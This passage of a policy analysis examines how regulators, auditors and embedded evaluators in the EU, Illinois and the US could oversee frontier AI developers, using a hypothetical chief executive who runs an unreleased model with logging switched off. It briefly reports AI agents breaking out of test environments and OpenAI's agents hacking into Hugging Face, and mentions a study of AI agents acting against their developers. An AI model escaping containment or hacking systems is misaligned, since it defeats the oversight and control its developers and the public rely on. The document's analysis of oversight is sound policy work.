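People who work with a provider of models or AI systems can securely report possible violations of the Act to the AI Office through the Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The wording appears to include contractors, whom California's special rules leave out. Reports can be anonymous, and the Office promises to treat them confidentially. Through other channels, the public can complain about AI systems, and businesses can complain about the providers whose models they build on.

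Protection from dismissal comes from the EU's whistleblower directive, not from the tool itself. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it treats a report to an EU body the same way as a report to a national authority. If an employee shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, her employer has to prove that it had a justified reason for the treatment other than the report.

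An administrator in San Francisco would have trouble enforcing these rights. He could still report anonymously, but anonymity would be almost his only protection under EU law.

The rules on access to the Commission's files could weaken even that. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company receives every document mentioned in them, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the whole file without redactions but may not pass on what they read. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings is treated as having agreed to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

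If one of the two administrators sent a screenshot of the disabled log, the Commission could black out his name, but the chief executive would know that only two people could have taken it. Uuk had asked for a rule that treats a complainant's identity as confidential by default, but the final regulation does not include it. He was thinking of businesses that depend on a developer's model, though the rule would also have helped employees.

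### Staff to check the answers

Anonymous tips and written replies are useful only if someone has time to check them. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked only on the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties, each provider would get between two and eight of them. The Office also has to deal with copyright, smaller providers and the AI systems that developers build on their own models.

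By comparison, the main US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012. They did not stop traders in the bank's London office from losing more than $6 billion on derivatives that year. A large staff does not guarantee that a supervisor will notice a problem, but a team of five is much less likely to notice one.

The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on model testing, and it can consult the scientific panel. These outside advisers can help it understand a difficult evaluation, but they cannot spend months reading one company's records.

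Fortune also reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. But its power to question staff on site covers only AI systems, so an official investigating only an unreleased model would apparently need an employee's consent to interview them.

In an open letter, the think tank Pour Demain and other organisations urged EU leaders to give the Office more capacity to verify what companies tell it. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing a model from the market.

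### Definitions that the companies write

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a problem that more staff would not fully solve. The Office judges companies largely by criteria that the companies set themselves. Under the Code, a developer has to justify its decisions at various points, but it has considerable freedom to decide what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification.

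She gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI cautiously counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model was capable but unwilling. If another developer counted refusals as failures, its model would look safer, and the Office could not easily compare the two models.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which a developer must make a judgement of this kind. Each developer would then explain what it chose and why, so officials could see which companies regularly differ from the rest and challenge them. She does not want regulators to fix the right answer to every such question, because the technology changes too quickly.

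Her examples concern testing and release, but companies also define the terms that matter for misuse by leaders. If the chief executive's approval is enough to authorise access under a company's policy, his private sessions were authorised, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no unauthorised access. The Office can avoid this problem by asking for facts, such as which accounts ran a model on which dates, and which records are missing.

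### Whether officials could see who has used a model

Whether employee-level access would answer such questions depends on the employee. A researcher can usually send prompts to an unreleased model but not read her colleagues' prompts. A security administrator may be able to see the usage logs and the list of people with permission to run the model. The regulation's phrase "all levels of access" appears to include the administrator's access.

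A developer could object that Article 92 gives access to a model, not to logs of what people did with it. CCIA Europe similarly argued that officials should get only the data they strictly need for the Act's purposes. The Commission could answer that the logs are part of the infrastructure that hosts the model, and that it needs them to judge the security that Article 55 requires. This answer is plausible if the evaluation is about security, but much less so if it is about whether the model can help make a biological weapon.

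Article 91 gives the Office a firmer basis for demanding access logs, because requests for information under it are not limited to the model. The Office could ask for the logs themselves, with accounts, dates and model versions, and would not have to accept a summary. The company could still dispute whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

In the hypothetical case, however, the logs for those weeks do not exist. Even if the company handed over everything it had, officials would see only an absence of entries, which might look like a quiet month. To find the gap, they would need records that the administrators had not switched off, such as the computing cluster's job schedule or the list of changes to its settings. Access to the hosting infrastructure could let officials look for these records themselves, without asking the chief executive's staff.

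Officials would have to act fairly quickly, since companies often delete technical records after a few weeks or months. The Commission's decision would also warn the company, and an administrator who can switch off one log may be able to erase another. If the records survived, officials would learn that someone had run the model and roughly for how long, but probably not what that person had asked it to do.

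## Auditors hired by the companies, July to December 2026

The EU's AI Office has few people to check what developers tell it, and by late September 2026 New York's office had hired only one full-time employee. Illinois and the White House turned to auditors outside government. Illinois made annual audits compulsory from 2028, and six companies promised President Trump that they would hire auditors by the end of the year. In both schemes the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in a management-commissioned attestation, although the Illinois law sets part of the audit's scope.

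### What an Illinois auditor must examine

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI developers. Most of the act follows the California and New York laws, with the same thresholds for a large developer and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

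The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that owns its shares, or from offering a bonus for a clean report. They do much less to counter an auditor's wish to be hired again the next year. The Act does not limit how many years a firm can keep the job, and it does not expressly stop the firm from selling the developer other services, such as advice on the controls it will later audit. General auditing standards restrict such arrangements, but the state has no body to check that auditors of AI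 companies follow them.

The developer has less control over the scope than it would in a SOC 2 report. The auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the Act. That section covers the developer's safety framework, its public reports on new models, its summaries of risks from internal use, and the truth of its statements about them. As in California, every framework must cover internal use and the protection of unreleased weights from insiders, so an executive cannot limit the audit to customer-facing systems.

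But the company writes the framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company has kept its promises. She could report the hypothetical chief executive's unlogged sessions as a breach if the company had promised in the framework to log all internal use. If it had promised only "appropriate monitoring", it could say that it had considered the monitoring appropriate.

Beyond checking the company's promises, the audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior people responsible for them enough power. The Act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper notes, so an auditor could simply confirm from the organisation chart that the company has a risk officer. A more thorough auditor could ask whether the head of security can refuse an instruction from the chief executive, and what happened the last time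 someone tried.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the developer may require her to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they would slow the comparison of months of usage records with the computing cluster's job schedule, which is her most likely way of finding the gap in the logs.

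The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework in Illinois also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have little past conduct to judge against the framework. However, developers will already have been sending the state summaries of their internal use for a year.

### Who reads the Illinois report

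Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as these concerns allow.

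If officials ask for the report, the developer must give them access, but only to the redacted version. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text. In this respect the law is weaker than California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have given the attorney general the full audit report on request.

The legislators seem to have expected officials to sometimes obtain unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers, because the Act exempts these from freedom-of-information requests if the state comes to possess them. The attorney general would need a reason to sue, but she might then get them in the lawsuit, since the developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

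An auditor who found evidence against the chief executive might have no safe way to tell officials. The Act lets the developer bind the auditor to confidentiality and provides no channel for the auditor to report directly to the state. The Illinois whistleblower rules copy California's and add the emergency management agency to the list of people whom safety staff may tell, but the list does not include the auditor.

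A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as one that breaks New York's law. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, but receiving a critical audit report is not. If an auditor honestly reported such a failure, the attorney general would have most of the evidence she would need to prove the violation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page text:

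1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
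4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The fourth layer could be useful against leadership risk. An auditor who reports to independent directors can tell them about the chief executive without going through him. How much this helps depends on the directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so the members of its committee would owe their seats to him.

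The other difficulty is that all four layers of controls deal with how models behave, not how people inside the company use them. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. A model that reads a regulator's email on the chief executive's instructions has done what its user intended. An auditor could examine every control on the accord's list without asking who inside the company had been using the model.

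The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually need to turn its measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

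### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contained no dates until the companies met Trump's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. That evening the White House published the following commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The list of companies now named SpaceX instead of xAI.

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
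| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply. The company and the auditor will probably agree on the scope between themselves, or the company will write its standards with the audit in mind. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no audit report in the summer of 2027.

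Missing a deadline carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Under the White House's schedule, a committee of each company's own board reviews compliance. The Super Intelligence Force, which lacks statutory authority, cannot demand an audit report or punish a company that hires a friendly audit firm.

A self-regulatory organisation might take on part of this work. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the industry set one up for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which examines its member firms and can bar individuals from the industry. But much of FINRA's power comes from a statute that requires brokers to join such a body, and from the federal regulator that oversees it. An AI version with neither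 would depend on companies agreeing to discipline one another.

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would handle misuse of the models. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer falsely advertised that it had been independently audited, the commission would be a natural agency to investigate.

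### An audit firm's criticism

Five weeks after the signing, Desai (2026), the head of an audit firm, objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord's promise of independence does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

She describes how a developer might hire a firm, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an assessment of the whole system. The same firm may have helped to design the controls it is testing. To prevent this, she wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and methods, and independent checks on their work. She also wants each report to state clearly what the assessor left out.

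Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as she acknowledges in her article. Rules that required accreditation would probably bring her firm business and could shut out unaccredited competitors, perhaps including non-profit groups that know far more about AI models than most accountants do. She accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks.

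Her criticism is persuasive despite the commercial interest, because anyone can check it against the text of the accord. Illinois's law addresses some of it with rules on fees, financial interests and experience. But her proposals would mostly help a buyer who wants to know how good a report is. A chief executive who wants to hide something could hire a well-qualified firm with no conflicts and set a scope that excludes his conduct. The firm would then honestly disclose in its report that it had not examined executives' use of the models.

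### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, worked at Anthropic on an outside review that went much deeper than a typical attestation. The effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model, most of which METR used to analyse the data.

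METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This bears on leadership risk because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a company widening its lead by having AI do the research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

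Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in the first paragraph that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

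Anthropic's reason is serious. If the evidence showed how the company had sped up its research, publishing it could help competitors do the same, and many people who worry about AI would consider that harmful. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions, including ones the company might not have welcomed. This concern does not apply in the same way to a regulator, which builds no models and could read the evidence in confidence. But no American regulator had a clear right to see the evidence. If METR's report had been an audit under the Illinois law, Anthropic could have argued that the same passages were trade secrets and sent the state the redacted version.

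METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that the company had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the developer describes the redactions, and the public has to trust its description.

The redactions also appear to have been unusually heavy. By comparison, METR reported that companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, except where the text noted it. That report was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers.

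### A public report and a private one

METR's access let it find a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report that outsiders could not have seen. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

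Anthropic could fairly reply that 1.97 is less than 2. In its private report, it also judged that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

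On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The review may have contributed to the decision, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

METR had disagreed with Anthropic before, writing in a review of an earlier risk report that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected, among other things, that a staff survey had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic invited METR back anyway. An invited reviewer can therefore criticise a company in public and keep its access, at least when the company's leaders tolerate it.

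METR does not need Anthropic's money, so it has less to lose than an accounting firm, but it can do nothing unless Anthropic gives it access. A leader with something to hide would not invite METR, or would give it a narrower question. The data on AI use that METR saw might have been close to the records that would reveal an executive's private sessions, but METR was using the data to measure the speed of research and had no reason to look up what the chief executive had been doing with the models.

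### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A reviewer also gets information from the company's employees, whom the company can discipline. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

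OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

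Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes briefing an outside evaluator can still give it something he was not supposed to share, and a developer that ignored the breach would be neglecting insider risk. A company can also enforce a vague rule selectively against people who embarrass it. Anyone choosing between these explanations would need the messages, the policy and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

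Whichever account is right, the company wrote the rules on what its staff could tell METR, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. An administrator who knew about his chief executive's unlogged sessions would have to consider this before mentioning them to a visiting auditor. He would have even less protection than Korbak had hoped for, because his job would not involve talking to auditors.

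Staff warnings can matter a great deal to an audit. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked into Hugging Face. According to the report, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. An auditor might have tested the written controls and found them satisfactory, but speaking freely with the worried employees would have shown which control to test first.

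### Whether an auditor can examine the people who hire it

Experience in other industries gives some reason for pessimism. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less.

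The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than an executive's conduct. But the Gujarat auditors favoured their clients even though they were not examining anyone as powerful as the head of a large AI company.

Supporters of private audit can reply that auditors should be better regulated, for example through accreditation. An auditor that could lose its licence, and with it all its clients, would have a reason to refuse a client's dishonest request. DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" for developers to hire. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

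Accreditation is better at screening out incompetent auditors than at stopping auditors from trying to please their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government officially recognized the large credit-rating agencies, and they gave their highest rating to many mortgage securities that later failed. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. A licensed AI auditor would face a similar temptation if the developer could choose its auditor from a list and switch to a more lenient one the next year.

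An audit scope set by law would help more against leaders, because the auditor would not have to justify awkward questions. If the law required her to list every period in which logging was off and to check the executives' own access, the chief executive could not tell her that these subjects were outside the engagement. Illinois has taken a step in this direction, and its legislature could add such items to the audit without giving any official the right to enter a developer's offices.

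The report could also go to someone other than the client. American law already has a similar rule for the auditors of listed companies. An auditor who finds an illegal act that has a material effect on the accounts, and sees that management and the board have not dealt with it, must formally report this to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it does not, the auditor must send her report to the commission, even if she resigns. Under a similar duty, an AI auditor who found that the logs were missing could go to the attorney general if the company refused to explain why. The duty would also protect the auditor, who could tell the chief executive that she had to report it.

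Changing who appoints the auditor would address the problem most directly. After the Enron scandal, Congress moved the hiring of listed companies' auditors from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to those clients and set up a board to inspect the auditors' work. The accord's independent board committee could do the same job if it chose the auditor, set her fee and had sole power to dismiss her. The published commitments do not require this. A state could go further and assign auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

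Private auditors also have advantages over the government testers whom the White House was drawing closer to itself. An accounting firm can pay experts more than a civil service can, and a president cannot easily tell it to delay an embarrassing finding. That independence would matter most if a chief executive and a senior official were misusing a model together.

With all of these changes, an auditor would come fairly close to an examiner, but she would still depend on cooperation. If the two administrators told her that a technical fault had caused the logs to fail, she could record her doubts and qualify her report, but she could not question the administrators under oath. She would also normally work from a plan drawn up months earlier, with a budget for each part. If she found something strange in the first week, she would have to ask the client to pay for the extra work, whereas an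 examiner could set aside her plan and investigate.

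## Proposals to put government evaluators inside the companies, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three members of the US Congress and the government of Hungary proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike hired auditors, these evaluators would answer to a public authority. Two other American bills would leave evaluation to private organisations but let the government block dangerous models. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

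### Three bills in Congress

Campaigners had called for binding rules since the summer's incidents with AI agents. In a letter to the Senate's leaders dated 16 September and published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The coalition also wanted Congress to preserve stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reported that senators were then negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws.

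By December, proposals to override state law had lost support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models.

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block a release, limit the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft in the House |
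| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for a release | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Summary published by Lori Trahan, a House Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would test a model before the company released it or deployed it internally. In the hypothetical case, officials would therefore have known about the chief executive's unreleased model before his private sessions began, unless the company could argue that letting a few people try a model was research and not yet deployment.

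The draft would also let CAISI, the department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This power could also reduce leadership risk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about leaders who no longer need their staff. A company that has to keep people in its research would still have staff who might notice an abuse and refuse to help.

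The draft's liability rule would do less against leaders, because it covers only unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months.

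Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. But the licence would be for releasing a model, so a chief executive who kept a model to himself would not need one.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. It covered only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and would have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary of 19 November replaced that ban with a minimum standard that states may exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

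The verification organisations come from the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two members. It would have required every large developer to retain at least one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), so they are closer to licensed auditors than to examiners.

The July bill did include strong emergency powers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, and criminal penalties for wilful violations. An executive who knowingly defied an order might be prosecuted personally, which makes the bill harsher towards individuals than the California and New York laws. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive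 every order.

However, the definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has the same weakness as California's. It may not cover a cyberattack that a chief executive directs himself.

### Hungary's proposal and the AI Office's workshop

Martino Lena notes that Hungary proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The AI Act gives officials no right to enter a company's premises to examine a model, and most of the laboratories are outside the EU, so a permanent team would need either a new law or the company's consent. The Commission normally has to propose such a law, so a member state cannot introduce one itself.

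The European AI Office has also opened registration for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, and the form asks applicants about their experience evaluating risks. The workshop creates no new powers, but the Commission can already demand every level of access that a developer gives its employees. An evaluator could therefore do much of the technical work of an embedded team without working in the developer's offices.

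Developers may also accept embedded evaluators voluntarily. A few days after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Martino Lena cites the two decisions as evidence that outside scrutiny still depends on what companies choose to allow.

### What embedded evaluators could learn about people

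The evaluators in these proposals would mainly test models. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions usage logs, private interviews with staff or reports on executives. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a power company's network needs access to the model and perhaps its weights, but does not need to know which employees have used it.

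Working in the building would still help a government evaluator. Over several months, she would learn which teams had access to unreleased models and which executives had unusual projects. An administrator who would never call a hotline might tell an official he knew well that someone had switched off the logging, though he would risk his job by doing so.

Congress could give embedded evaluators the powers of examiners without changing much else in the draft. It could let them read usage logs and the computing cluster's job schedule, and speak privately with any employee, regardless of confidentiality agreements. It could also require them to report suspected misconduct by an executive to someone outside the company. If that person worked for the commerce secretary, political leaders could suppress the report, so a copy should also go to an inspector general or a state attorney general.

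### How the midterm elections changed the prospects

Before the November 2026 elections, Democrats feared that Republicans would pass their own AI bill in the weeks before the new Congress met (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles most AI bills, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Democrats then won control of Congress from January 2027.

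That helps bills that leave state laws alone. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have blocked many state laws, and the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours of its publication, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Technology companies will keep pressing for a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

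The change of control does not guarantee a law. Any bill that has not passed by early January expires and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that pass, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is therefore valuable, but the bill would need many more Republicans. Trump may not oppose everything in it, since his administration has already restricted the release of some models. However, his executive order rules out using its review process to create compulsory licences.

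### What bank examiners can demand

Bank supervision is one model for the powers a resident evaluator might need. Teams of federal examiners work on the largest American banks all year, and US law lets the examiners of national banks investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, without prior suspicion. In the hypothetical case, an examiner with these powers could decide to check access controls, compare the logs with the job schedule, and then question the two administrators under oath.

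A bank must also file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, however small the sum, if it has good reason to suspect that one of its directors, officers or employees took part in a crime against the bank or through it. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank must tell the other directors and may not tell the suspect. California's AI law has no such prohibition.

Bank examiners usually raise problems confidentially. Federal Reserve examiners send the bank's board of directors a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. If the bank does not fix the problem, the supervisor can lower its confidential rating, which may prevent it from expanding, and negotiate a private agreement on what it must do. The next steps are public orders with legal force, and fines.

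This secrecy lets a bank admit a weakness without frightening its depositors. An AI developer would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a gap in how it protects its model weights. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't see if supervisors keep postponing the next step.

### Powers over individual executives

American regulators can remove a banker and ban him from the industry. They have to show that he broke the law, acted unsafely or breached his duty to the bank. The misconduct must also have harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited him, and it must have involved dishonesty or a wilful or persistent disregard for the bank's safety. In urgent cases regulators can suspend him while the proceedings continue. A bank in trouble must notify its regulator before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the regulator can object.

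Britain reviews senior bankers more systematically. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints a chief executive, finance director or other senior manager. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish her personally, but they must show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped this before the regime started.

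In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two bank regulators, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that he had not properly checked whether a supplier was ready.

Jes Staley's case is closer to leadership risk. In 2016 Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising an executive he had hired. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job. He left in 2021, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior roles in finance, because he had let Barclays mislead the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulators could punish one of the most powerful people in British banking, but it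 took them years.

An AI law could borrow the statement of responsibilities without the rest of the regime. One executive would be personally responsible for keeping complete logs of internal use, including the chief executive's. If the chief executive wanted private sessions, the responsible executive would have to refuse, report him or risk her own career. That might make her more willing to resist him than a company policy would. Hashim and colleagues mention no power to vet or remove executives in any of the three American bills.

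### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, addressed this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) by using banks' size rankings within the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Examiners in each district concentrate on its largest banks, so a bank that ranks among the top five in its district gets more attention than a similar bank that ranks lower in another.

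The economists matched such banks and compared them. Those that received more attention held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. The economists worked for a supervisor, and the districts may differ in other ways, but the study's design is much better than simply comparing closely and loosely supervised banks.

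Evidence from the 1980s also suggests that supervision limits risk-taking. In 1983 the regulator of savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and the number of examinations fell sharply. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 paper that lenders in the region took more risk than lenders elsewhere while supervision was weak, and that their failures later proved costly. A fall in oil prices also hurt the region, so the effect on risk-taking is clearer than the effect on failures.

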